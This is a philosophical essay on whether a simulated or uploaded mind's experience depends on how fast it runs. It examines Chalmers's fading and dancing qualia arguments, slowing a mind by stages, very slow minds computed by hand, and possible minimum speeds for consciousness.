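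If the pause comes in the middle of the woman's headache, the state sequence and the causal rules are the same whether or not she feels a thousand years of pain. Someone who thinks that her experience supervenes on these can say that the pause affects when she has the experience but not what it is like. They cannot also say that she might have felt a thousand years of pain that a woman whose computer never stopped would not have felt. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously is treating physical time as one of the things that experience depends on.

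Shiller's paper is mainly about another complication, which is that clusters of graphics processors running language models often interweave the computations for many chat replies. Shiller argues that even if one of these computations would be conscious on its own, it is unclear whether the interwoven ones would contain many minds or at most one. He thinks both answers are coherent. The same doubt arises when uploads run more slowly because they take turns on one computer. The other programs' steps make no difference to an upload's experience if only the order of its own steps matters, but they might if experience depends on all the physical events in the computer.

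Campero and colleagues also cite *Computing in the nick of time*, in which Ritchie and Klein argue that for many computers, correct timing is part of the task. Their example is the Atari 2600 version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats rows of dots in a maze. A television of the time drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console's display chip was designed for symmetrical backgrounds, but players don't eat the dots symmetrically. The program therefore had to supply the left half of each line before the television began to draw it, then change the data just before the television drew the right half. Changing the data too early or too late would spoil the picture.

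Ritchie and Klein argue that timing is more than a practical requirement like low cost, because an ugly and expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a console that keeps missing its deadlines fails at its task. They also argue that including the deadline in the problem, so that the machine computes both an answer A and the time T at which it is due, doesn't explain how the machine reliably delivers A at T. To explain that, an engineer has to know about the hardware.

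Ritchie and Klein use the example to answer van Gelder and Port. If the brain is a computer that has to meet deadlines set by the body and the world, then the fact that thought happens in real time is an objection only to computational explanations that leave time out.

But such deadlines are not a problem for speed invariance in a closed simulation. In Ritchie and Klein's account, they come from the other systems that a computer has to work with. If the technicians simulate the console, the television and the player together and halve the speed, each line takes 127.2 microseconds by the outside clock. The program also takes twice as long to supply the data, so the data still arrive on time and the game looks normal to the simulated player. A real console running at half speed would supply the data too late for an ordinary television. Slowing the woman's world along with her brain likewise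 extends the deadlines that her brain has to meet.

### Does a millisecond matter?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects more directly. He is responding to Chalmers, who asks readers to imagine a perfect simulation of a brain that reproduces every process that affects how the brain works. Godfrey-Smith doubts that "perfect" has a clear meaning here. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the simulation than in the brain, or two processes are slightly less synchronised, the two systems work similarly but not identically. He thinks discussions of functionalism have generally ignored such details, although in brains "timing is a big deal".

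Part of his case concerns the relative timing of events. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. In van Swinderen's view, brains combine the sharp electrical spikes of single neurons with slower electrical rhythms that spread over large areas. The rhythms make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the rhythms. A neuron may contribute to the activity of one group of cells if it fires at one moment, and to that of another group if it fires slightly later. Campero and colleagues mention smell as a possible case in which the exact timing of spikes matters as well as how often they occur.

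Uniform slowing would leave all this intact, just as a faster computer would not disturb the signal delays that Myers worried about. At half speed, a neuron that fires a quarter of the way through each cycle of a rhythm would still do so, and it would still fire with the same group of cells. These facts about the brain are a reason to think that experience depends on relative timing, but they give no reason to think that it also depends on the number of seconds.

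Another of Godfrey-Smith's claims does conflict with speed invariance. He writes that if the process underlying an experience goes on for another millisecond, the experience is different. The subject may be unable to tell which of two experiences was longer, but "one experience did go on for a bit longer than the other". If a millisecond makes a difference, a thousandfold slowdown must make a large one, since it turns a 20-minute headache into one that lasts nearly two weeks.

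A defender can agree that the slow headache lasts longer and still deny that it feels different. The length of an experience might not be part of what it is like to have it, just as the time a photograph spends on a wall is not part of what it shows. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to believe that tiny differences in duration are absent from experience, but he offers little reason to think that they are present, and he says elsewhere that he puts no weight on arguments about who has the burden of proof. Everything the woman could report is consistent with both his claim and the defender's reply.

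He has a separate reason to doubt that she exists, and it applies to digital consciousness at any speed. He thinks that to produce experience, a computer would need a real version of the brain's large-scale rhythms, with the right physical relations between its parts, and that numbers in memory describing the rhythms would not be enough.

Other theories that tie consciousness to physical dynamics mostly deny the same assumption, that a program could be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the view that consciousness depends on "intrinsically organised, self-maintaining physical dynamics" and not on which computation a system implements. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, in which continuous processes, from the flow of ions to the activity of the whole brain, are closely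 tied to one another and to metabolism. Seth adds that living things have to work constantly against their own decay. If these views are right, experience does not supervene on the abstract computation. It could still supervene on physical events and the ratios between their durations, because if decay slowed down by the same factor as metabolism, a living brain would repair itself as well as before. A theory that denies this has to hold that the number of seconds matters in itself. For example, if consciousness required electrical rhythms of forty cycles a second, a brain that normally produced them would lose consciousness at half speed, because it would produce only twenty.

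## Can a gradual change of speed show that experience stays the same?

If a mind were conscious at full speed and unconscious at half speed, it would have to lose consciousness somewhere in between, either gradually or all at once. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) applies this kind of reasoning to the replacement of a person's neurons with silicon chips. Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers argues that they would stay the same throughout the replacement, because otherwise a rational person could be badly wrong about their own experience and unable to find out. A similar argument about speed gives some reason to doubt that slowing a mind dims its experience, but much less reason to doubt that slowing stretches it.

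### Fading qualia

Chalmers wants to show that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He defines functional organisation by how each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on outside input. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

Now suppose that a silicon robot has the same organisation as Chalmers but no experience at all. The argument then goes as follows.

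1. Surgeons replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. They continue one neuron at a time until his brain matches the robot's.
2. His organisation never changes, so he says and judges exactly what he would have without the surgery.
3. He is conscious at the start and, by assumption, unconscious at the end. So his experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
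4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, wipes out a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature has jumps like this.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which he watches a basketball game and sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red. He has a slight twinge where he used to have a throbbing headache. Yet he insists that the colours are bright and that his head is throbbing.
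6. It is implausible that someone whose reasoning works perfectly could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So his experience neither vanishes nor fades, and the robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers calls the person at the halfway stage Joe. He accepts that Joe involves no contradiction and claims only that anyone like him is unlikely to exist in the real world. Experience fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgement change too. Some blind people sincerely deny that they are blind, but Chalmers thinks their ability to form beliefs is damaged, unlike Joe's.

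The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. Chalmers replies that horror would need some brain process to support it, but the remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in someone enjoying a basketball game.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the fading argument cannot rule this out. A system halfway between them might see purple and call it "red". It would still see differences between colours wherever it claimed to, so it would not be badly wrong in the way Joe is.

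Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment. He compares the systems with 10 percent of the brain replaced, 20 percent, and so on. Somewhere in this series, two adjacent systems must have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue. These two differ in only a tenth of their brains. Chalmers imagines surgeons installing a silicon copy of that tenth in the head of the one who still has neurons there, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. Each time they flip it, his experience of an apple on his desk changes from red to blue or back. He is looking straight at the apple, but he notices nothing, because his organisation is the same as if nobody had touched the switch.

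Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's error, because the change is sudden and happens in full view. He once thought it made the stronger argument, but Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers later preferred the fading qualia argument.

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers discusses speed only as a loophole in the switching argument. A circuit that ran much slower than the rest of the brain would not work properly, so the surgeons cannot switch between a fast circuit and a slow one. They could slow the whole system first and do the experiment at the lower speed. This would show that slow neurons and slow chips produce the same experience, but not that slow and fast neurons do. Chalmers admits that a change of speed might invert qualia, but says it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could. That seems fair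 for colour, since nobody has suggested why slowing a brain should turn red into blue. It is less fair for felt duration, because an experience that lasts longer might well feel longer.

Chalmers does not describe an experiment in which the speed changes gradually or flips back and forth. In *Mind Uploading*, he returns to the fading argument and imagines tiny robots that learn to simulate a person's neurons and then replace them, but again he does not vary the speed. Mogensen's thought experiment about welfare runs each simulation at its own speed, and Lee's doubles a brain's speed once, before the pain begins. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers minds whose functions all slow down or speed up together. But it applies functionalist claims to these cases, whereas Chalmers uses his cases to argue for functionalism. The two speed arguments that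 follow are reconstructions on Chalmers's model and should not be attributed to him.

### Slowing by one per cent at a time

Suppose the woman in the closed simulation has a headache all day. Once a minute by her own clock, the technicians reduce the simulation's speed by one per cent. After n reductions it runs at 0.99ⁿ times full speed, and the 688th reduction brings it just below a thousandth of full speed. By then, about eleven and a half hours have passed for her and about ten weeks for the technicians.

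| Reductions so far | Speed | How long a note of two seconds by her clock lasts outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 99% | 2.02 seconds |
| 69 | 50% | 4 seconds |
| 229 | 10% | 20 seconds |
| 458 | 1% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 688 | 0.1% | about 34 minutes |

Suppose she feels nothing at a thousandth of full speed. If the pain stops suddenly at the 400th reduction, for example, then a one per cent difference in speed separates a throbbing headache from none at all. If the technicians used smaller reductions, an even smaller difference would have the same effect. If the pain fades instead, at some point she has only a slight twinge but lies in a dark room and complains that her head is splitting. By the proof about noticing, she has the same memories and beliefs at each step as she would have had at full speed, so she is as wrong as Joe and equally unable to find out.

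This argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that slowing a mind dims its experience. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that slowing stretches experience, as the version of mirroring based on seconds implies. On that view, a two-second note feels like half an hour by the end. But her experience is full and vivid at every stage, and a note that lasts twice as long as another by her clock also feels twice as long. She resembles the system that sees purple and calls it red. She would be wrong to say that notes feel as they did in the morning, but it is easier to believe that she would miss a gradual change over many hours than that Joe would be wrong about what is in front of him.

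### Flipping the speed

The technicians can make the change sudden by switching the speed in the middle of an experience. The woman listens to a note that lasts ten seconds by her clock. After five seconds, they halve the speed, so the second half of the note takes ten seconds by an outside clock. If slowing stretches experience, the second half feels twice as long to her as the first. If they switch the speed back and forth every second, each second feels alternately twice as long and half as long as the one before. She pays full attention and notices no change. Chalmers's principle is that rational people who are paying attention can notice a significant change in their experience. If it applies here, her experience did not change.

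In some ways, this argument works better for changing speed than for replacing neurons. Chalmers can switch only a small part of the brain at a time, because replacing half of it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. His argument therefore doesn't rule out slight differences in experience that add up from several changes too small to notice. The technicians replace nothing, so they can go from full speed to a thousandth of it in one step.

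Chalmers also warns that if material details could alter qualia unnoticed, our own qualia might be changing all the time, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing. Likewise, if processor speed could alter an upload's experience unnoticed, its experience of time might be constantly stretching and shrinking, since ordinary processors change their clock speed many times a second to save power and keep cool.

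But the argument works only if it is absurd that she could miss the change. A person can notice an apple turning blue by remembering how it looked a moment ago, and can notice a note dragging by comparing it with a heartbeat, a clock or a train of thought. She would miss the change because, when the whole simulation slows down, all of these slow down with the note. If she recalls the first half of the note during the second, recalling it also takes twice as long, so any stretching would affect the memory too.

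A defender could reply that the chips preserve Joe's judgements, which explains his failure to notice too but doesn't make it any less strange. However, Joe is wrong about how vivid his colours are and how many shades he can see. By contrast, if slowing only stretches experience, the woman is right about how durations compare and misses only a change that affects them all equally.

### What neuron replacement leaves unchanged

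The analogy between replacing neurons and changing speed is also weak because the replacement keeps the timing fixed. A chip that did a neuron's job a thousand times too slowly would disrupt the rest of the brain, so the chips have to match the neurons' timing as well as their responses. Joe goes through the same states as someone with an ordinary brain, at the same times by the clock. If the fading argument succeeds, it shows that a change of material makes no difference to experience when the organisation and timing stay the same. It doesn't show whether a change of timing would make a difference.

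Chalmers's definition of functional organisation refers to previous and next states but not to seconds. By that definition, the fast and slow runs have the same organisation, so his principle that organisation determines experience implies that speed does not change experience. A more cautious principle is that two systems have the same experience if they have the same organisation and also take the same number of seconds over each process. Every case of neuron replacement fits both principles. Anyone who uses these cases to support Chalmers's principle, and then applies it to a slow simulation, has assumed that the number of seconds makes no difference to experience.

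Mogensen explains that two systems have the same organisation in Chalmers's sense only if they realise "corresponding states at corresponding times". The fast and slow runs meet this condition if we match times by their place in the sequence, but not if we match them by an outside clock.

The reconstructed arguments can replace Chalmers's principle with the proof that the woman judges the same things at every speed and the claim that a rational, attentive person is not badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers presents this claim as a generalisation from the cases we know. But those cases all involve people whose brains run at roughly the same speed, so extending the claim to a mind running at a thousandth of that speed is a large step. He faces a similar problem with silicon, since nobody has observed a person whose brain is half chips.

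### Vague boundaries and faint handwriting

Mogensen offers a way for people who think that consciousness requires a biological brain to resist the fading argument without accepting that anyone like Joe could exist. If an experience is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain, then as chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity.

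Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is certainly not a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether the patient still has his original vivid experience, but he certainly does not have a different one. So there is no stage at which he definitely sees pale pink and calls it bright red, and no single neuron whose loss clearly ends his experience. He may mistakenly say that he is definitely conscious when this is indeterminate, but that would not conflict with anything we have observed, because there are no uncontroversial examples of indeterminate consciousness.

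The objection also applies to some views about speed. Suppose again that consciousness requires an electrical rhythm of around forty cycles a second. After 29 reductions of one per cent, the rhythm is just under thirty, and it may be unclear whether that is close enough to forty for consciousness. There could be a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the woman has her usual headache, but certain that she doesn't have a milder one. This would help someone who thinks that slowing eventually ends experience, but not someone who thinks that slowing stretches it, because on that view she definitely has an experience at every speed, and the experience changes.

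Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a vivid experience would end suddenly when the patient lost one particular neuron. Mogensen argues that this need not be mysterious. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. What an experience presents might likewise stay the same while the activity that carries it degrades. People mostly learn about their experiences by attending to what they present, so the patient's failure to notice the degradation would not be surprising.

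This comparison applies even more directly to speed. If someone reads the sentence aloud at half speed, the reading takes twice as long, but the socks it describes don't change colour. Those who reject mirroring can say that, similarly, the woman's experience might last longer without presenting a longer note. That would explain why she notices nothing even though something about her experience has changed. But this explanation helps defenders of speed invariance at least as much as critics. Mogensen mentions that some philosophers, including Chalmers, think that what an experience is like is determined by what it represents. If they are right and the slow experience represents the same note, then what it is like to have that experience is also the same.

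Mogensen also discusses an attempt by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez to show how experience could vanish suddenly. In their model, the vividness of experience, H, changes according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on the number of active neurons. While L is above −1/4, H can stay at a positive value, which is about 0.71 when L is only just above that limit. If L falls just below −1/4, the only value at which H can settle is zero, so losing one more neuron could extinguish a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that the model's inventors give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys this equation. He adds that H still passes through all the values between 0.71 and zero on its way down.

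Even if the equation were right, uniform slowing would not have this effect. Running everything at r times the original speed multiplies the right-hand side by r, so it is still zero at the same values of H. A vivid experience that was stable at full speed would therefore also be stable at a thousandth of that speed. Slowing could extinguish experience in this model only if it also changed L.

### Slowing only part of a mind

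So far the woman has had nothing unchanged to compare her experience with. The technicians could try to give her a comparison by slowing only her vision. If they halved its speed, then after ten seconds of a song she would have seen only the first five, and she would notice at once that the singer's lips were far behind the voice. People also notice when one item in a series seems to last longer than the items around it, as in the oddball experiments that Lee discusses. But the subject's judgements change in both cases, so neither can show whether experience could change while judgement stayed the same.

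To keep her judgements the same, the technicians need buffers, which hold each signal until the part that needs it is ready. Suppose that her vision now takes 0.2 milliseconds for each step, while the rest of her mind still takes 0.1. The rest then waits 0.1 milliseconds at each step for vision to finish. Every signal arrives at the same step as before, so she remembers, believes and reports the same things. But the buffers also prevent her from comparing her vision with the rest of her mind, because nothing in the rest changes while it waits.

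The technicians could also slow her neurons one at a time, which is closer to what Chalmers's surgeons do. Suppose each simulated neuron has its own processor, and slowing a neuron makes its processor take a thousand times as long over each step. Once the first neuron is slowed, all the others have to wait for it at every step, working for 0.1 milliseconds and then waiting for 99.9. The whole simulation therefore drops to a thousandth of full speed at the first change. Each later change only replaces one more neuron's waiting with slow activity.

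This is awkward for someone who thinks that slow activity stretches experience but that waiting does not. They would have to say that a note feels almost normal in length when one neuron is slow and a thousand times longer when all of them are, even though an outside clock measures the same length in both cases. They would also have to say what the listener experiences when half of the neurons are slow, such as all those that handle vision. Perhaps the singer's performance would seem to last far longer to her eyes than to her ears, and she would still report that sight and sound matched.

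Mogensen considers a similar problem for his own reply to Chalmers. If surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, the patient might lose his visual experience, keep the rest, and fail to notice that he was blind. Mogensen avoids this result by appealing to holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the neurons for hearing cannot produce a conscious sound on their own when the visual neurons no longer contribute to experience. Either the patient has the whole original experience, or he has none of it, or it is indeterminate whether he has it. Someone who thinks speed matters could likewise deny that the woman's slow visual neurons produce a separate, slow visual experience. But holism alone does not settle how long the whole experience would feel. The problem does not arise with uniform slowing, because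 every part slows down together.

### Can a rational person be wrong about her own experience?

Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so Mogensen argues that Chalmers can't answer by rejecting it. Other philosophers might reject it because they accept a theory like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, according to which activity within small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. The processes that produce reports might not have access to this activity. But then a healthy person's judgements could fail to match their experience, which Chalmers considers implausible.

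Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, raises a similar objection to the switching argument. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same before and after the switch. A commenter sided with Chalmers, pointing out that Chalmers had never called such a failure a contradiction. They disagree about how reliable introspection is likely to be, and the switching experiment cannot settle that because the patient says the same thing whoever is right.

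The philosopher Ned Block, whom Mogensen cites, questions whether Joe is free from malfunction. Joe has faded experiences but judges them to be vivid, so his introspection seems to have gone wrong. Chalmers says that Joe's mind works as well as the original because it has the same organisation. Block replies that this assumes the very point in dispute, which is whether organisation is all that matters. Mogensen agrees that the fading argument needs a firmer basis, but he still finds Joe's case bizarre and would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

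Block's objection applies to speed as well. The woman's introspection follows the same rules at half speed as at full speed, but whether it still works correctly depends on what it is supposed to detect. It does if its job is to detect how long one experience lasts compared with another, but if its job is to detect how long an experience feels, and that depends on seconds, it gives the wrong answer at every speed but one.

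Chalmers expects that if surgeons ever carried out the switch, the patient would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". The woman would also report that the note sounded steady throughout, but she would say this whether or not her experience had changed.

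## Could a mind run so slowly that it is no longer a mind?

If the woman's program takes 10,000 steps a second at human speed, it takes ten steps a second at a thousandth of that speed. But the argument for speed invariance sets no lower limit. If her experience is the same at ten steps a second, it should also be the same at one step a year. At that speed, people could work through the program by hand.

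### Pails, pens and paper

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) asks whether the parts of a mind must exchange information at some minimum speed. He imagines replacing the pulse between two neurons with a penny that someone carries from one pail to another. The pails could be light years apart, and the carriers could walk.

A neuron takes very roughly ten milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a second of thought may contain chains of about a hundred signals, each sent only after the previous one arrives. If the pails are one light year apart and the carriers walk at five kilometres an hour, each trip takes 216 million years. A hundred such trips take about 22 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

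One person with a pen could do the same job. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that this person doesn't need to know that the game is chess.

To estimate how long a clerk would need for one second of experience, we have to assume how much computing the brain does. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, cites a figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Suppose that a program could reproduce the brain's activity with that many operations, and that the clerk takes ten seconds over each and never rests. The time needed is

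10¹⁵ × 10 seconds = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Dennett warns that Sejnowski's figure might be far too low. If eight billion people could share the work evenly without waiting for one another's results, they would finish in about two weeks.

A larger team could be faster still. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) consider a network with one person for each neuron and a child carrying messages along each connection. It would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times Earth's population. If each message took ten seconds, a chain of a hundred messages would take about 17 minutes, so the network would run at a thousandth of human speed. The Churchlands think that if the network copied the brain's pathways faithfully, we should presume it could think.

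The clerk does not get a toothache by working through a program for one. Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that a defender of computational theories would expect a second subject, separate from the clerk, to have the toothache. He quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who suggested that two such minds might have separate experiences "along different time scales".

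### Does a mind have to be quick?

Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it cannot look after itself. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one of which is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs a million times slower. Only the fast machine could steer a body through the world. If it takes half a second to step out of the way of a car, the slow one takes nearly six days. Dennett says we might therefore call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

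Dennett means speed relative to the surroundings, so this need not contradict speed invariance. He writes that if the events that mattered to an intelligence happened a hundred times more slowly, it could slow down by the same factor "without any loss". He also denies that going above some critical speed creates a "mysterious emergent effect". He adds that slowing down the outside world, "if that made sense", would help the slow machine as much as speeding up the machine would.

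The idea of a very slow mind makes sense in a closed simulation. When the technicians slow the woman's program, they also slow the simulated car, so at any speed she steps back before it reaches her. Dennett's objection applies to an upload that has to cross a real street.

Dennett requires a mind to run fast enough to work with the senses and limbs of a robot or organic body. The woman's body is only simulated. If this means she has no mind by his standard, then she has none at full speed either, so it is not an objection to slowing her down.

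Dennett also suspected that only organic brains could run the right program quickly enough to control a body as well as people do. Molecules inside each neuron might do much of the computing, too quickly for an electronic model to match. He compared this to the weather, which the supercomputers of the time could not simulate accurately in time to predict it. If this prediction about hardware were true, a digital mind might have to live in a slowed world, but that would not show that it had no experience there.

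Suber separates the speed that a creature needs to survive in its environment from the speed, if any, that its parts need to produce a mind. Dennett gives a reason only for the first requirement. Suber infers that if only relative speed matters, pennies moving between distant pails could make up an intelligence.

### The luminous room

Many people would still say the pennies obviously feel and understand nothing. Searle relied on a similar reaction in his Chinese room argument. He imagined sitting in a room and using an English rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers would read like a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Suber thinks much of the argument's persuasive force comes from the room's slowness, which would be misleading if speed makes no difference.

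The Churchlands illustrate the danger of such reactions with their own thought experiment. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose that a critic stands in a dark room and moves a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the critic declares the theory false. The Churchlands reply that the magnet moves too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If it goes up and down once every two seconds, the waves are 600,000 kilometres long, while those of orange light are about six ten-thousandths of a millimetre long. The magnet's waves are of the same kind as light, but they are too long for the human eye to detect.

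The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker applies this to thought, arguing that Searle has slowed the computation so much that we no longer recognise it as understanding. Like Maxwell's critic, we may be trusting an impression formed at the wrong speed when we look at the clerk's desk.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replies that the cases differ. Physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause everything that light does, but a program's symbols have no physical powers except to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program. If the Churchlands mean the symbols, he says, the analogy fails. If they mean the physical machine that carries the symbols, the analogy works but does not support a theory on which the machine's physics is irrelevant.

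According to the Churchlands, Searle replies that speed is irrelevant and that "a slow thinker should still be a real thinker". He agrees on this point with the defenders of speed invariance, although he denies that a program could produce a mind, whatever its speed.

The analogy also gives some support to critics of speed invariance. Slow electromagnetic waves can't do some things that fast ones can, such as make someone see. Critics could say that slowed computation likewise remains computation but loses the power to produce experience. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, dismisses the idea that computation turns into a mind once it is fast enough as "merely an ad hoc speculation". He objects that people propose it to save computational theories from Searle, without any independent reason to believe it.

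Another weakness of the critic's version of the analogy is that the waves in the luminous room are slow while the eye works at normal speed. In the woman's slowed world, her eyes slow down with the simulated sunlight, so she sees it as before. The luminous room therefore shows that slow thought might be hard for us to recognise, but gives no reason to think that the thought would be absent for the thinker.

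### A fast traveller and a frozen brain

The case of the clerk is also the basis of an argument against computational functionalism. Vasco's *The pen and paper argument* presents a version from a website that collects arguments about digital consciousness. If a conscious program exists, someone could work through it by hand over a thousand years and produce an experience identical to one second of yours. The experience would still seem to last only a second. According to the argument, anyone who finds this unbelievable should doubt that consciousness is a matter of computation.

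A commenter named Toby did not see why the thousand years were supposed to be a problem. If someone travels at close to the speed of light, everything in their brain happens slowly as measured from Earth, but nobody concludes that they are unconscious. A traveller moving about 150 metres per second slower than light has one second of experience for every 17 minutes on Earth.

Vasco answered that the traveller's brain is not slow when measured by a clock on board. Computational functionalism implies that a program could be conscious even if it ran extremely slowly by a clock beside it, and the case of a fast spaceship does not test this. He suggested that the closest real case is a brain preserved by freezing, which he does not believe is conscious. Toby replied that measurements from Earth are just as valid as measurements from the ship.

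Both are right about the physics, but Vasco's answer defends the idea of a minimum speed. Like the duration of a pain, a mind's speed can be measured by a clock that travels with the brain, and by that clock the traveller's brain runs fast enough.

The frozen brain is a poor test for a different reason. Cooling slows some chemical reactions much more than others, and freezing stops most of the processes that carry signals. The brain therefore stops going through its usual states instead of going through them more slowly.

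### Any speed above zero

Anyone who defends speed invariance without a minimum speed has to accept that the clerk could produce a toothache over 317 million years, if a computer running the same program could produce one at all. There is a good case for accepting this, because the program's state at every step is the same as in a fast run. The clerk's pages leave out nothing that the computer would compute, and it is hard to see how taking longer could remove the toothache.

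We may also be bad at imagining slow minds. Suber notes that if we read a book at one word a year, we would lose the story, but he thinks this may only show what speed suits our brains. A reader whose whole brain ran slowly enough might follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Maudlin concludes that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about our ability to understand our own languages. Such aliens would also be wrong to conclude from our slowness that we felt nothing.

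Someone who thinks a mind can be conscious at any speed above zero can still deny that a stopped program is conscious. Suber asks whether an intelligent program on a disk in a drawer might have some kind of momentary experience. A defender can say that zero is a special case because a program running at any constant speed above zero eventually gets through any stretch of experience, while a stopped program never leaves its first state, and no state causes another.

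The defender also doesn't have to find minds wherever the right states occur in the right order. In a post called *Computation*, Pruss (2024) imagines a machine stirring a tank of black and white paint. By chance, the paint forms pictures of the successive steps of a computation at regular intervals, with thousands of years of meaningless swirls in between. Each picture helps cause the next. Even so, Pruss thinks the tank is probably not computing, because the slightest disturbance of the paint would ruin every later picture. The clerk passes this test, because the calculation would still carry on correctly if someone smudged a digit but left it readable.

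Extreme speed has a more awkward consequence. In another post, Pruss imagines a computer made of perfectly rigid gears that mesh without any gap. Turning the crank would move every gear at the same instant, so a single turn could carry out all the computation of a lifetime. On a computational theory, someone could then live through many subjective years while no time passed outside. Pruss thinks a computationalist should accept a similar result rather than add a rule that a mind's computations must be spread out in time. Real gears bend and take time to push one another, so the case is physically impossible. But anyone who says the amount of time makes no difference still has to explain why some time is necessary, or accept that it isn't.

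### A minimum speed

The alternative is to say that experience stops below some speed and explain why it stops there. Speed matters in other parts of nature. Suber gives the example of a balloon, which shrinks when cooling slows the air molecules inside it. He also mentions a comparison between mind and turbulence from George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Water in a pipe one centimetre wide flows smoothly at low speeds but can become turbulent above about 20 centimetres per second.

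Each of these thresholds depends on the balance between two opposing processes. The balloon shrinks because the air outside still presses on it as hard as usual. Water becomes turbulent when its momentum overcomes its internal friction, which is why honey would have to flow thousands of times faster to do the same. But if everything slows down in the same proportion, the balance stays the same, just as a film of a turbulent stream still shows the eddies when played at half speed.

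A threshold of this kind could therefore matter if only the clock were slowed, but not if every physical process in the processor slowed by the same factor. Suppose experience required the signals from one tick of the clock to be still settling when the next tick came. Even halving the usual clock speed could then end the mind's experience, because the signals would settle well before the next tick. Nobody has given a reason to believe experience has this requirement, but it is an example of a threshold with an explanation.

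Suber recalls a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that suggests comparing how fast the parts of a mind communicate with each other and with things outside it. The neurons in one brain exchange information quickly with each other but slowly with other people's neurons, through speech and behaviour. Perhaps this difference in speed is what makes them parts of one mind. If so, pennies carried between distant stars might move too slowly to form a mind if their carriers talk to their neighbours every day. A closed simulation would avoid this problem because its parts exchange no information with anything outside it.

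The pen and paper argument mentions a different restriction, a minimum intensity of computation in space and time. Using Sejnowski's figure and a brain volume of 1.2 litres, a brain carries out about 800 million billion operations per second per cubic metre. A clerk in an office of 30 cubic metres carries out one operation per cubic metre every five minutes. With a minimum between these two rates, the brain would count as conscious and the clerk's calculation would not, but the rates differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰, and the proposal doesn't specify where between them the minimum lies.

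According to the argument's own commentary, such a restriction would be hard to justify, but it might lead to testable predictions. Scientists could not test the restriction by asking the woman, because she would give the same answers above and below the minimum. They would have to find evidence in living brains, where changing the intensity usually changes the organisation too.

Anyone who proposes a minimum speed must also explain what happens just above and below it. Suber compares a mind to an engine that splutters and dies below a certain speed, and to a bulb that gradually dims. Both possibilities raise the difficulties that came up when the technicians slowed the woman by one per cent at a time. Someone who believes in a minimum can accept those difficulties, perhaps by saying that consciousness has vague boundaries. Like the objection about physical time that Campero and colleagues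 list, a minimum speed would not rule out all digital minds, since it could exclude the clerk while allowing a fast computer.

### Strange machines at ordinary speed

The clerk differs from a brain in material, layout and size as well as in speed, so any of these differences could make the case seem absurd. Changing only the speed can test whether speed is responsible. If the clerk could write 10¹⁵ results a second, and so calculate a toothache in one second, people who doubt that writing in ink could produce pain would probably doubt it as much as before.

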